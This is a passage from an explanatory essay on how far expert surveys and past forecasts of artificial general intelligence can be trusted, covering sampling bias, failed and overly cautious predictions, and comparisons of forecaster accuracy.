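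The sample may also be unrepresentative. AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers and analysed 1,580 responses. The organisers think the sample probably included too few people from the leading companies, which publish less than they used to. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may instead include too many people who are optimistic about their field.

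### The record of past forecasts

In 1965 Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but they still can't. More recent enthusiasts have made similar mistakes. According to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, Elon Musk expected AI to be more intelligent than any single person by the end of 2025. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI would be broadly better than almost everyone at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, and the later of those dates is still a year away.

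Forecasters have also been too cautious. AI Impacts' median date moved from 2059 to 2047 between its 2022 and 2023 surveys, as ChatGPT became famous. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected the longest 80 per cent horizon to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, Mythos Preview had already reached 3.1. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up AI research by only 15 to 30 per cent this year, while METR estimates that it has roughly doubled the speed at Anthropic.

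Some forecasts have moved less. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported a median estimate of an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040 to 2050, a range that includes the latest surveys' dates of 2042 and 2050. This agreement doesn't independently confirm the forecasts, since researchers know what their colleagues have predicted and none of these dates has arrived.

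We can't use short-term accuracy to decide whom to believe about AGI either. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that subject experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests) did about equally well on 38 questions that could be settled by mid-2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found no significant difference in accuracy between people who expected human-level AI by 2030 and people who expected it later. Both groups can predict next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about what those scores imply.

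Expert opinion counts against the claim that AGI is obviously impossible. Only 3.9 per cent of the researchers in the Cybernews poll thought nobody could ever build it. But expert opinion is much weaker evidence for any particular year, because rewording the question can move the answer by half a century. The reasons researchers give are more useful than their dates because people can test them. For example, if a researcher says that models can't learn a new job from a month's experience, someone can give a model that experience and see whether it learns the job.
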